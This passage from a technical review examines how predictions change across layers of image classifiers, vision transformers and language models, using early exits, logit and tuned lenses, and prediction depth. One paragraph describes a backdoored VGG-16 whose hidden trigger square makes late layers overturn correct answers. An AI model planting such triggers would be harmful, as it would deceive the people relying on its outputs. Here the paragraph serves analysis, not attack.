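which is zero if layer $j$ adds the same thing whether or not layer $i$ has acted. A similar formula isolates what three or more layers produce only together. Across seven language models and groups of two to six adjacent layers, this joint component grew during training in all 35 combinations, relative to the last layer's update. Deleting it always hurt more than deleting a random vector of the same length. For groups of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, it multiplied perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) by 809, against 2.0 for the random vector. In Amber-7B the factors were only 1.8 and 1.05. The method has to run layers with their neighbours removed, on vectors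 that may never occur in normal use, and this could inflate the component.

Kim and Lim's result counts more against a literal committee of independent layers than against refinement, since a layer must read an estimate to correct it. The result also fits a compromise that Liu and colleagues allow for, in which groups of layers have different functions and averaging happens within each group. One group could then converge on an answer that the next group replaces.

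Pure averaging can also produce revisions. Suppose A and B start tied, and four layers change A's lead by +0.6, −0.9, +0.5 and +0.4 logits. The running totals are 0.6, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, so the leading answer goes from A to B and back to A. Small updates of similar size can therefore cause frequent revisions when two answers are close.

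## Image classifiers with predictions at several depths

A small update can change the leading answer when two answers are close, so researchers have to count how often trained networks lose a correct answer. Kaya and colleagues did this early on for four convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. The networks were VGG-16, ResNet-56, a wide ResNet and MobileNet. They tested each on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and slightly larger photographs. Six internal classifiers and the final output give seven predictions per image.

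### Correct answers that do not last

Their main case is the frozen VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet. For each depth, the table shows the percentage of all test images for which the correct class first led at that depth, and how many of those images the final output got wrong.

| Prediction (share of the computation) | First correct here | Of these, wrong in the final output |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 (15%) | 24 | 3 |
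| Classifier 2 (30%) | 15 | 4 |
| Classifier 3 (45%) | 14 | 3 |
| Classifier 4 (60%) | 6 | 2 |
| Classifier 5 (75%) | 8 | 3 |
| Classifier 6 (90%) | 4 | 1 |
| Final output | 4 | 0 |
| Never correct | 25 | 25 |

The final accuracy was 59% and the cumulative accuracy was 75%, so lost answers made up 16% of all images and 39% of the errors. The final output kept about seven in eight of the correct answers that appeared at the first classifier, but fewer than three in four of those that first appeared at a later one.

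The gap between cumulative and final accuracy was 4 points on CIFAR-10, 13 on CIFAR-100 and 14 on Tiny ImageNet. Kaya and colleagues report that lost answers account for up to half of a network's errors. That share is largest on CIFAR-10, even though the gap is smallest there, because the four networks' average error is only about 7.5% and 4 points are roughly half of it. On Tiny ImageNet, the average error is 42%, and 14 points are a third of it.

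Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*, found the same contrast in MSDNet, a convolutional network that gives an answer at several exits, all trained together. On CIFAR-100, its average accuracy rose at every exit. But about 30% of test images were classified correctly at one exit and incorrectly at a later one, and for about 25% the probability of the true class fell by at least 50 percentage points from one exit to a later one. For one image, that probability was about 75% at the second exit, near zero at the fourth, about 80% at the fifth and sixth, and near zero again at the last. The 30% is not comparable with the 13 points above, because it includes images that were classified correctly again by the last exit.

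### What several tries would yield anyway

Cumulative accuracy counts an image as correct if any of the network's seven predictions is right. Uniform guessing explains little of the result here, although it explains much on two-option tasks. With 200 classes, six random guesses would include the right class for only 3% of the errors, compared with the observed 39%.

Independent errors among partly accurate classifiers are a more serious rival explanation. Suppose that on a third of the images two classes are so close that every classifier picks the right one half the time, independently of the others. The final output then gets half of these images wrong, which is a sixth of the total, and for nearly all of those errors at least one of the six internal classifiers is right. This produces a gap of about 16 points without any layer removing anything.

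Separately trained networks show how large such an effect can be. *Confident Multiple Choice Learning* (2017) trained five copies of the same network on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. A single VGG network misclassified 10.65% of test images, but all five were wrong on only 3.27%. For about 69% of a typical copy's errors, at least one of the other four had the right class. For ResNet-20 the share was 73%. Both figures are higher than the half that Kaya and colleagues report, even though there were fewer predictions per image and they did not come from different depths. With enough models, almost every image gets at least one correct prediction. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that only 4.7% of ImageNet's validation images were misclassified by all 66 models.

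This comparison overstates the effect of chance, because separately trained networks differ more than classifiers attached to one network do. It shows that a gap of this size can arise without the network losing correct answers, but it doesn't rule out such losses. A fairer control would extend the earlier idea of a second classifier on the last layer to six, each weakened until its accuracy matched that of one internal classifier. The baseline would be the number of images the network gets wrong but at least one of these six gets right, and only the excess over that number could be attributed to depth. Kaya and colleagues report no such baseline.

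Their other results suggest that the internal classifiers had little confidence in many of the lost answers. They gave these answers an average probability of about 0.3, which is well above chance with 200 classes but below the average of about 0.6 for other correct predictions. When VGG-16 was allowed to stop at the first classifier whose confidence passed a threshold, its accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.4% at best. Always picking a correct classifier when there was one would have raised it to 75%.

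Jazbec and colleagues combined the exits by multiplying the scores of all exits so far, so a class needs support from each of them to remain the prediction. Right-to-wrong changes on CIFAR-100 fell from about 30% of images to about 13%, and accuracy improved slightly. Combining predictions smooths a trajectory by construction, but the accuracy gain suggests that some of the reversals were noise in individual exits.

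### Misleading detail, backdoors and false labels

Kaya and colleagues have a different explanation, based on 46 test images that only the first internal classifier got right. They suggest that the first classifier responds to the prominent object while later layers pick up finer, irrelevant detail. To check, they used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image with the most influence on a prediction. On a picture of a banana, the first classifier relied on the overall shape, while the final output relied on the exposed tip and classified the picture as ice cream.

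The explanation is plausible for the banana, but 46 images are few enough to be lucky guesses. The other six predictions were all wrong on about 2,550 of the 10,000 test images. If the first classifier had narrowed each of those to 55 classes that included the right one, and then picked at random, it would also have got about 46 right. Grad-CAM can't confirm the explanation, because it shows which parts of an image a classifier relied on but not whether the same detail would mislead the network again.

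Their backdoored network is much better evidence that late layers can overturn a good answer. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that a malicious trainer builds into a network. This one, a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, labelled almost any picture with a small white square in the bottom right corner as a dog. It was 92% accurate on clean images. On images with the square, the accuracy over the last stages was:

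| Prediction | Correct on images with the trigger |
|---|---|
| Classifier 4 | 87% |
| Classifier 5 | 76% |
| Classifier 6 | 38% |
| Final output | 12% |

Even the final 12% accuracy came mostly from real dogs, because the network labelled 98% of these images "dog". Seven classifiers with independent errors would not produce a one-way fall of 75 points. The early answers were also confident, since stopping at the first classifier with a confidence of at least 0.8 brought accuracy back to 84%. The natural errors on Tiny ImageNet look different, because the correct answers were less confident and the network replaced correct answers from every depth with wrong ones.

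Late layers can also learn to override a correct class without an attacker. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 after giving 40% of the training images random labels. They decoded each layer by the $k$-nearest-neighbour method, which finds the 30 training images with the most similar activations and takes their most common label. This method has no weights to train, which removes one source of random variation. In the early layers, the mislabelled images resembled others of their true class, but in the later layers the decoded answer moved to the memorised false label. These were training images, however, and an ordinary test image has no memorised label.

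### Disagreement between layers as a warning

Whether or not the early answer was right, disagreement along a trajectory is informative. Kaya and colleagues measure it with a confusion score, which adds up the distances between the final output and the six internal predictions:

$$\text{confusion}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \sum_j \left| p_L(j) - p_i(j) \right|$$

Here $j$ runs over the classes. They then rescale the score using its mean and standard deviation on the training images. For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, the average score was −0.29 when the final output was right and 0.71 when it was wrong, a difference of one standard deviation. The network's confidence separated the two groups less well, averaging 0.93 when the output was right and 0.71 when it was wrong.

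Of the 4,135 errors, 5.5% had a lower confusion score than the average correct output, while 24% had higher confidence than the average correct output. An alarm that used these averages as thresholds would miss those shares of the errors, but it would also flag too many correct outputs to be usable. Still, the intermediate predictions contain information about reliability that the final confidence lacks. A high confusion score doesn't mean that an earlier layer was right, since the score is also high when the network passes through several wrong answers or reaches the right one only at the end.

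Baldock and colleagues record instead when the disagreement stops. Their prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every reading matches the network's final answer:

$$\text{depth}(x) = \min\{\,l : \hat{y}_k = \hat{y}_L \ \text{for all } k \ge l\,\}$$

If the readings after layers 1 to 5 are cat, dog, cat, cat, cat and the output is cat, the depth is 3, because every reading from layer 3 onward matches the output. The researchers trained 250 ResNet-18 networks on different random subsets of the data, so that each image was sometimes in the training set and sometimes held out. Predictions that settled early were more often correct and more often the same in all the networks. Those that settled late depended heavily on the starting weights and the training subset. This fits the toss-up account of many revisions, since an answer that settles late in one network may well settle differently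 in another training run.

For some images, though, networks regularly reach the right answer at an early layer and then get it wrong at the output. Baldock and colleagues picked 100 CIFAR-10 images whose average prediction depth was low when they were in the training set and high when they were held out. The birds in this group included ostriches. Nearest-neighbour decoding at layer 4 classified 98% of the images correctly, compared with 25% for the full network.

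The selection nearly guarantees such a result, because a low depth in training means that an image resembles its true class from early on, and a high depth when held out means that the early readings differ from the output. The selection also requires the labels, so nobody could use it to correct new images. But the depths are averages over many networks, so the pattern can't be due to chance in a single classifier. The 100 images are the most extreme in the dataset, so they don't show how common such cases are.

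Later researchers have applied prediction depth beyond image classification. Belrose and colleagues compute it for language models with the tuned lens, and *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) uses it to test whether language models' wrong answers settle later. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) builds it into a visual tool for inspecting image classifiers. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) applies a similar measure, commitment depth, to models that classify rows of a table, and finds that predictions settle later on harder tasks, on average. The paper measures a row's ambiguity as its distance to the nearest row of another class divided by its distance to the nearest row of its own class, so lower ratios mean more ambiguous rows. The median ratio was 1.52 in a group with stable predictions and 0.81 in a group with changeable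 ones, so revisions were concentrated where the classes overlap.

None of this work yields a rate of lost answers, because prediction depth, like the flip rate, ignores the truth.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and treats each as a token. The standard design adds a class token, and the output head turns that token's final vector into scores. All token vectors have the same length at every layer, so the logit lens can decode any of them.

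Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, did this for seven ViT variants. They scored each reading by the position of the correct class in the ranking:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{number of classes ranked above the correct one}}{\text{number of classes}}$$

The average score rose with depth in all seven, for both the class token and the patches. This is refinement on average, but the score barely changes when a network loses a correct answer. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it falls only from 1 to 0.99 when the correct class drops from first place to eleventh.

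Vilas and colleagues also found that the share of images with at least one final-layer patch that decoded to the correct class was higher than the network's accuracy. They conclude that the network keeps information about the correct class even for images it misclassifies. That is probably true, but a ViT has dozens or hundreds of patches, so this measure is cumulative accuracy computed over patches instead of layers. Their comparison with an untrained network rules out blind guessing as the explanation, but many partly informed guesses could still raise the score.

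Decoding patches does not work in every accurate classifier. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) compared the true class's score on patches showing the object with its score on background patches. In ViT-B/16, a standard model, the object patches scored higher on 98.4% of images. In DeiT-S/16, also an accurate classifier, they scored higher on only 1.4%, so a map of the decoded patches looks inverted. Maps from CLIP and similar models, which match images with captions, were inverted too. Schaffer and colleagues also prove that a small transformer can implement the best possible rule for a simple task with either pattern. Most of the standard models that Vilas and colleagues studied are of the kind where decoding patches works.

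Vilas and colleagues trained linear classifiers on every patch and layer of ViT-B/32. In some inner layers, these classifiers identified the class more accurately than direct decoding did, but their scores did not predict which patches mattered to the network's decision.

Predictions decoded from the class token are more relevant to lost answers. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, decoded this token at every layer of ViT-B/16 before and after further training on blurred or noisy images. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. The correct class also first took the lead at an earlier layer on average, and this change was larger for blur than for noise. The average includes only images on which the correct class leads at some layer. Further training may have changed which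 images qualify, so the averages before and after may cover different sets of images.

Gao and colleagues do not report how many of those images ended up misclassified, which is the number of lost answers. No one appears to have published a count, in 2026 or earlier, of how often a vision transformer's own class-token reading gives the right class midway and the wrong one at the end.

The closest substitute comes from *Vertical Fusion* (Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues, 2026). *Vertical Fusion* trained a separate small classifier on the class token at each of the twelve layers of DINOv2 ViT-B, a network trained on unlabeled images, for each of 16 datasets. The "final answer" here is therefore the output of the last layer's added classifier, not of the network's own head. Depending on the dataset, between 18% and 76% of the images misclassified at the last layer were classified correctly at some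 earlier layer. Four of the datasets illustrate the reasons for this range. One of them, PCAM, consists of tissue images in two classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Last-layer errors | Right at some earlier layer | Layer 11 wrong, layer 12 right | Layer 11 right, layer 12 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 10,971 | 18% | 10,667 | 1,356 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 948 | 44% | 807 | 203 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 132 | 67% | 128 | 33 |
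| PCAM | 2 | 4,202 | 69% | 1,191 | 1,070 |

On ImageNet, the last layer changed almost eight times as many predictions from wrong to right as from right to wrong. On PCAM the two numbers were nearly equal, so most of its changes cancelled out. The first layer's results show the role of luck even more clearly. On PCAM, its classifier was right on 43% of the images the last layer got wrong, but PCAM has only two classes, so any answer that differs from a wrong one is right. On ImageNet, it was right on only 7 of the last layer's 10,971 errors, fewer than the 11 expected from uniform guessing.

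Di Salvo and colleagues argue that the corrections do not come from diversity among the layers, because layers disagreed less on datasets with more recovered errors (a correlation of −0.77). But they measured disagreement only on images that both layers got wrong. If a dataset has only two classes, both layers must have chosen the same wrong class for those images. Datasets with few classes will therefore tend to have little disagreement and many corrections by chance, which could produce the correlation by itself.

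In their data, the last layers of three different ViTs included a right answer slightly more often than all twelve layers of one network. On average across nine datasets, at least one of the three last layers was right on 90.7% of images, compared with 89.3% for the twelve layers.

The earlier layers are still useful. Di Salvo and colleagues trained a larger classifier on all twelve layers at once, and it scored 82.0% on ImageNet, against 78.1% for the best single layer. A perfect selector, which chooses the right layer for each image, also scores 82.0%. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the larger classifier scored 99.6% and the perfect selector 99.3%, so some of the gain must come from combining evidence across layers on images that every single-layer classifier got wrong.

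## Language models on ordinary text and multiple-choice questions

Language models provide the best evidence for smooth refinement. Every position in ordinary text has a next word, so researchers can check millions of predictions from each layer against the word that followed. On multiple-choice questions, however, the accuracy of these predictions often stays near chance for half the network or more and then jumps.

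### Predictions that improve with depth

nostalgebraist first applied the logit lens to GPT-2 in 2020. According to Belrose and colleagues' summary of that work, each layer's predictions converged roughly monotonically on the final answer. Early layers gave nonsense or simple guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech, and later layers gave better guesses. One exception was a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice. GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word became the top prediction only in the last few layers.

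Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on 16.4 million tokens of held-out text for each model. In the Pythia models and in GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger model from EleutherAI, perplexity fell with each successive layer, so the predictions improved. A lens trained for one layer worked on neighbouring layers with only a modest rise in loss, which suggests that the format of the residual stream changes gradually too.

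These curves average over all tokens, so the predictions for many individual tokens could still reverse between layers. The tuned lens also makes a falling curve likely, because it predicts the model's final output, and such predictions generally improve as fewer layers remain.

A layer's predictions can be compared with people's guesses, which don't depend on the network. Psychologists ask volunteers to complete a sentence, and the share who choose a word is called its cloze probability. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) compares these shares with the predictions of Pythia, GPT-2 and RoBERTa at each layer. By this measure, the predictions improved on average with depth. The correlation typically grew from layer to layer and was highest at the last layer in all three models, reaching 0.45 in Pythia.

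The improvement doesn't depend on attention either. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) trained tuned lenses for Mamba and RWKV, recurrent language models that carry a fixed-size summary of the text instead of using attention to access every earlier token. Like transformers, these models add each layer's output to a residual stream. Perplexity again fell monotonically with depth. Mamba's earliest readings repeated the input because Mamba encodes and decodes tokens with the same matrix.

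### Four stages

Layers at different depths contribute to this improvement in different ways. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* tested GPT-2 and Pythia models by deleting single layers and swapping neighbouring ones. The altered models generally kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy, but predictions collapsed when the first layer was deleted and, in Pythia, when the last two layers were swapped. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that a middle layer doesn't need the exact output of the layer before it.

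From these and other measurements, the paper proposes four stages:

| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and the first layer is indispensable |
| Feature engineering | Builds up features of meaning | Trained classifiers find more and more information, but the logit lens comes hardly any closer to the final output |
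| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidates for the next token | The distance to the final output starts to fall quickly, and neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Removes leftover features and adjusts confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

On this account, most progress towards an answer happens in the second half of the network. Belrose and colleagues' curves, however, fall from the first layers onward. The two results are compatible if useful information accumulates from the start but only later takes a form that the output head can decode.

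A model may lose a correct answer in the last stage. In some Pythia models, predictions became less certain in the final layers, and the paper cites earlier work in which late layers changed a correct token to an incorrect one. The paper presents the stages as a hypothesis, with fuzzy boundaries that may differ for particular kinds of token.

### Common words first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) examined which tokens ranked first at each layer. They gave GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and read every layer with the lenses published by Belrose and colleagues. At Pythia-6.9B's first layer, the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia made up more than 75% of the top-ranked predictions, compared with about a third at the last layer.

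Most of these early predictions had changed by the final output, including about 80% of the first-layer predictions in the top-ten group and nearly all of those outside the 100 most frequent tokens. Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine". In their explanation, a layer with little context can do no better than predict from word frequencies, and later layers replace that prediction once attention has gathered more of the text.

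The 20% that survived is more than chance would produce. The top-ten tokens together make up a third of final predictions, an average of about 3.3% each, so first-layer guesses unrelated to the final predictions would match them about 3.3% of the time. Agreement could reach 20% by chance only if a single token accounted for at least a fifth of all final predictions. The first layer probably uses the current word, which is enough to favour "the" after "of".

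It is less clear that the guesses come from the network. A lens that could extract nothing from a layer would minimise its training loss by always predicting the average of the network's final outputs, whose most likely token is a very common word. Gurnee and colleagues traced the base rates in tuned-lens readings of Claude Sonnet 4.5's early layers to the constant $b_l$, which is part of the lens.

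Gupta and colleagues checked for such a bias. They retrained the lens with updates for the most frequent token cut by a factor of 1,000, and that token still dominated the early readings. This makes it unlikely that the token dominated simply because the lens had trained on it too often, but it doesn't show whether the base rates are in the residual stream or in $b_l$. Repeating the count without $b_l$ would help distinguish these possibilities.

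### Options first, then a choice

Gupta and colleagues found a similar sequence on tasks with a fixed set of answers, including labelling film reviews as positive or negative and MMLU, a large set of exam questions with options A to D. Each prompt included four worked examples. The valid options rose to the top of the ranking within roughly the first half of the network. In the later layers, the leading option on MMLU kept switching, with some preference for A in the middle. On film reviews, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

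Activation patching, which replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another, supports the division into two phases. In this experiment, activations from a film review replaced those at the same layer in an MMLU question, at the position where Pythia-6.9B produces its answer. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when the replacement was at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was at a late one. The switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top, so on this point the lens matches the model's behaviour.

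The patching result concerns when the model fixes the set of possible answers, not whether it then switches among them. The evidence for switching is weaker than it appears because Gupta and colleagues plot each option's average rank over all questions. If each later layer shifted the scores slightly towards a different letter, the option with the best average rank would keep changing even if the top option stayed the same for most questions. Counting the changes within each question would show how often the model revises its answer.

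### Refinement and revision at once

A change in prediction from "the" to "Paris" is a revision, but smooth refinement can also produce it when the early layers have little information. The 80% flip rate that Gupta and colleagues found using Belrose and colleagues' own lenses therefore doesn't contradict the falling perplexity.

The importance of a revision depends on how much support the abandoned answer had. If a layer gives "the" a probability of 6% and no other word more than 4%, switching to another word is a small revision. In Kaya and colleagues' experiments with a backdoored image classifier, many of the correct early predictions had a confidence of at least 0.8. A flip rate counts the two cases equally. A more informative count would include a revision only if the layer had given the abandoned answer a clearly higher probability than it gives that answer on average over all inputs.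 This would exclude most of the default guesses.

Early guesses can also create lost answers by accident. A layer that predicts "the" everywhere is right whenever the next word is "the". If later layers predict a different word at some of those positions, the network loses a correct answer that was not based on the context.

### Words that GPT-2 gets right and then loses

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applies the tuned lens to GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. For each layer, it reports the share of tokens for which the correct next token is the top prediction and the share for which that layer is the "first lock-in". We can use these results to calculate a figure comparable with those for image classifiers.

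The "lock-in" column must count the first time the right token takes the lead, whether or not it stays there, although the name suggests that it does. The shares add up to 46.9%, and the remaining 53% of tokens are "never" locked in. If every locked-in token stayed correct, the shares would add up to no more than the last layer's accuracy, which is 39.0%. The column's running total is the cumulative accuracy.

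| Reading | Right at this layer | Right at this layer or an earlier one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0 |
| Layer 4 | 12.6% | 15.0% | 2.4 |
| Layer 7 | 24.6% | 28.3% | 3.7 |
| Layer 9 | 34.9% | 40.2% | 5.3 |
| Layer 10 | 37.3% | 43.9% | 6.6 |
| Layer 11 (last) | 39.0% | 46.9% | 7.9 |

GPT-2 Small predicts about 8% of tokens correctly at some layer but gets them wrong at the last. These tokens are one in six of those it gets right at any layer, and they make up 13% of its final errors. The corresponding figures for Kaya and colleagues' image classifiers were 4% of pictures on CIFAR-10 and 14% on Tiny ImageNet. The comparison is rough because GPT-2 Small has thirteen readings per token, while the image classifiers had seven per picture.

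Uniform guessing can't explain the 8-point gap, because the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, but near-ties can explain some of it. The "correct" token is only the one that happened to come next in the text. After "She opened the", "door" and "box" may be about equally likely, so a switch between them can lose the correct answer even though neither prediction was a mistake. The thirteen readings also come from separately trained lenses, whose errors add to the gap. The tuned lens's tendency to forecast the final answer reduces it.

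Balogh also counted gains and losses directly for the last layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately. He identified seven neurons that tend to fire together when the text is predictable. On the 77,950 tokens where all seven fired, the MLP made the correct token the top prediction 7,674 times and displaced it from the top 3,530 times. Accuracy on these tokens therefore rose, even though the average probability of the correct token fell by 2 percentage points.

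Dividing a network's computation more finely can show revisions that the network never made. Balogh added up the same MLP's output one group of neurons at a time for the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the". The top prediction went from "moon" to "the" and back to "moon", and 10 of 12 prompts showed this pattern. But the network adds all the groups at once, so "the" was never the top prediction in any of its actual states and appeared only because of the order in which the groups were added.

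Reading a prediction between a layer's parts is valid when the network computes those parts one after the other, as GPT-2 does with attention and the MLP. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses these half-layer readings on character-counting questions to find where a model suppresses the correct count.

### Tokens that settle in order

Researchers who study language models call the point where the leading answer stops changing a saturation event. Baldock and colleagues call the layer where this happens the prediction depth. Every trajectory has such a point unless the leading answer changes at the very last layer, so a saturation event isn't evidence that the answer settled abruptly.

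In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) extended the definition to the second and lower places in the ranking. They applied the logit lens to 60,000 tokens of news text in GPT-2 XL, 5,000 images in the vision transformer ViT-L/16, and 5,000 recordings in the speech model Whisper. On average, the places settled in order, starting with first place. This order held for the top five places in GPT-2 XL but only for the top three in Whisper.

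Lioubashevski and colleagues conclude that a transformer performs a series of separate tasks, first determining the top-ranked token, then switching to the next-ranked one, and so on. In their view, this challenges the idea that layers gradually refine one prediction.

This is hard to accept because, in the same paper's control experiment, an untrained GPT-2 XL with random weights also settled its tokens in order, up to the fourth place. That network had learned no tasks, so at least part of the order must come from the architecture or the measure itself.

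The measure itself probably contributes a good deal to the order in which the ranks settle. A token that loses first place usually drops to second, so second place can seldom settle while first place is still changing. The spacing of the scores has a similar effect, because the largest few of many random numbers lie furthest apart. For exponentially distributed numbers, the average gaps between first and second, second and third, and third and fourth are in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3. Later layers tend to change the residual stream proportionally less, because each adds to a growing total, and a small late update can swap the fourth and fifth tokens without displacing the first.

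To test the idea of a switch, Lioubashevski and colleagues took two positions in a text where GPT-2 XL's final prediction was the same word. In their example the word was "artist", which settled as the top token at layer 25 for one position and layer 40 for the other. They copied the residual stream from layer 25 of the first position into the next layer at the second. The top token at the second position then usually settled immediately, which almost never happened when they copied from a layer before the first position had settled. But the copied vector already had "artist" as its top token, so the experiment shows that a settled answer stays settled when it is moved, without isolating a switch that is separate from the answer.

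The study also provides little evidence about late revisions, since it includes only tokens whose top prediction had settled by 85% of the network's depth. Its most useful result for lost answers is that, when the top prediction was wrong, the second-place token was correct 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, against 17% if it was determined only in the last layer. This suggests that the right answer is often a stable second choice, even when it never ranked first in an earlier layer.

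### One decisive layer

Multiple-choice questions are a clearer case of abrupt commitment. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four sets. They read every layer with the logit lens and ranked only the tokens A, B, C and D.

Their hard decision layer is the one where the eventual answer makes its largest average gain in rank. If $\bar r_\ell$ is the average rank, after layer $\ell$, of the option that leads at the end, the layer is

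$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell}\left[\bar r_{\ell-1} - \bar r_{\ell}\right]$$

Every model has such a layer because every curve has a steepest step, so the evidence for abrupt commitment is the size of that step. For Qwen3-4B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the average rank of the eventual answer went from 2.42 to 1.01 in one layer. Random ordering gives 2.5, and 1 would mean that the eventual answer always ranks first. For Llama-3.1-8B the step was smaller, from 2.54 to 1.52.

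The table shows accuracy on CommonsenseQA and on SuperGPQA, which consists of graduate-level questions.

| Model | Question set | Decisive layer | Before | After | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | CommonsenseQA | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama | CommonsenseQA | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Granite | CommonsenseQA | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Mistral | CommonsenseQA | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
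| Qwen | SuperGPQA | 25 of 36 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Llama | SuperGPQA | 23 of 32 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Granite | SuperGPQA | 33 of 40 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Mistral | SuperGPQA | 20 of 32 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe the "before" and "after" figures in one place as averages over all the layers on that side, and in another as the accuracy of single layers. If they are averages, they can't show how much accuracy rose in one step, so the ranks are better evidence of a jump. The ranks suggest that Qwen's answers become almost completely fixed at one layer, while the other three models still change some answers afterwards.

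Llama's accuracy on SuperGPQA fell from 0.41 to 0.32, the only sizeable loss among the 16 combinations of model and question set. For at least nine of the 100 questions, Llama therefore had the right answer at some layer and a wrong one at the end. This is true even if 0.41 is an average over layers, because at least one layer must then have scored that high. But with so few questions and so many combinations, one fall of this size could be due to chance. When Llama was trained further on similar questions, its accuracy rose from 0.31 after the decisive layer to 0.40 at the end.

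### Undecided, or only unreadable

Accuracy near 25% before the decisive layer, like any poor logit-lens reading, could mean either that the model has no answer yet or that the lens can't decode it. A letter such as "C" expresses an answer especially indirectly, since the model may first represent the option's content and only later convert it into a letter.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that the answer labels affect accuracy at intermediate layers. They replaced the letters with numerals on QASC, a set of science questions that require combining facts. Before its decisive layer, Llama's accuracy was 0.28 with A to D, but 0.43 with 1 to 4 and 0.42 with i to iv. The questions were the same, so some of the apparent indecision with letters came from the format. Qwen's accuracy rose more gradually with roman numerals than with letters. It was lower after the decisive layer (0.57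 vs. 0.70) but slightly higher at the end (0.77 vs. 0.72).

*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) still finds a jump without using the output head. Rana asked four models 2,256 factual questions with recurring answers, such as which country a person is a citizen of. For each layer, he averaged the residual-stream vectors of all the questions to which a model gave the same answer, and called this average the answer's centroid. He then checked whether the vectors for new questions lay closest to the centroid of the answer the model went on to give.

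In every model, the share of questions that passed this test rose sharply at one layer, between 47% and 71% of the way through the network, from 28% to 35% just before that layer to 67% to 83% at it. The jump is not just a side effect of the logit lens. When Rana removed the directions that the output head uses to produce the answers' names from the vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, the share near the end of the network stayed at 94%.

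The readings before the jump were already above chance. The share was 6% to 8% with shuffled answers and 11% to 18% with a method that used only the spelling of the question. So the vectors at that point contain some information about the answer, perhaps general associations with a name.

To find out whether the models use this information, Rana moved the vectors of wrongly answered questions:

$$h' = h + (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}})$$

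Here $c_{\text{given}}$ is the centroid of the model's wrong answer and $c_{\text{right}}$ is that of the correct answer. Before the jump, this move corrected at most 1% of the errors. At 90% depth it corrected 83% to 97%, while random moves of the same length corrected only 2% to 4%. The early failures were not due to small moves, because when Rana enlarged the early moves in Llama-3.2-1B to 44% of the vector's length, they still did no better than random ones.

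These results concern only the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Rana suggests that the answer may arrive there from other positions at the jump and overwrite what was there, though he did not test this. Gupta and colleagues' patching result is consistent with this idea, since their early replacements at the last position did not stop the model from choosing a valid letter. The model could then have formed the answer at an earlier word before it showed up at the last position. For factual questions, the evidence points to a real change at the last position, but the model may already have had the answer before that change.

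A model may also commit abruptly to a wrong answer. Rana's centroids follow the model's answer, whether or not it is correct. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reports the same for a model that answers questions about recordings. When that model gave a false answer, the wrong concept typically took hold at about the depth where correct answers first appear, and no later layer revised it. Reading the prediction from an earlier layer would not recover a correct answer in such cases.

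### More layers for harder questions

Several studies support the idea that models settle easy answers in earlier layers than hard ones. If so, an average curve would make many abrupt changes at different depths look like one gradual improvement.

Gupta and colleagues recorded the layer at which the model's eventual prediction first becomes the top-ranked one. In Pythia-6.9B, this happened around layer 5 on average for words such as "the", and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. The difference is partly an effect of the default guesses, because if a lens shows "the" whenever it has little information, predictions of "the" will appear to be settled very early.

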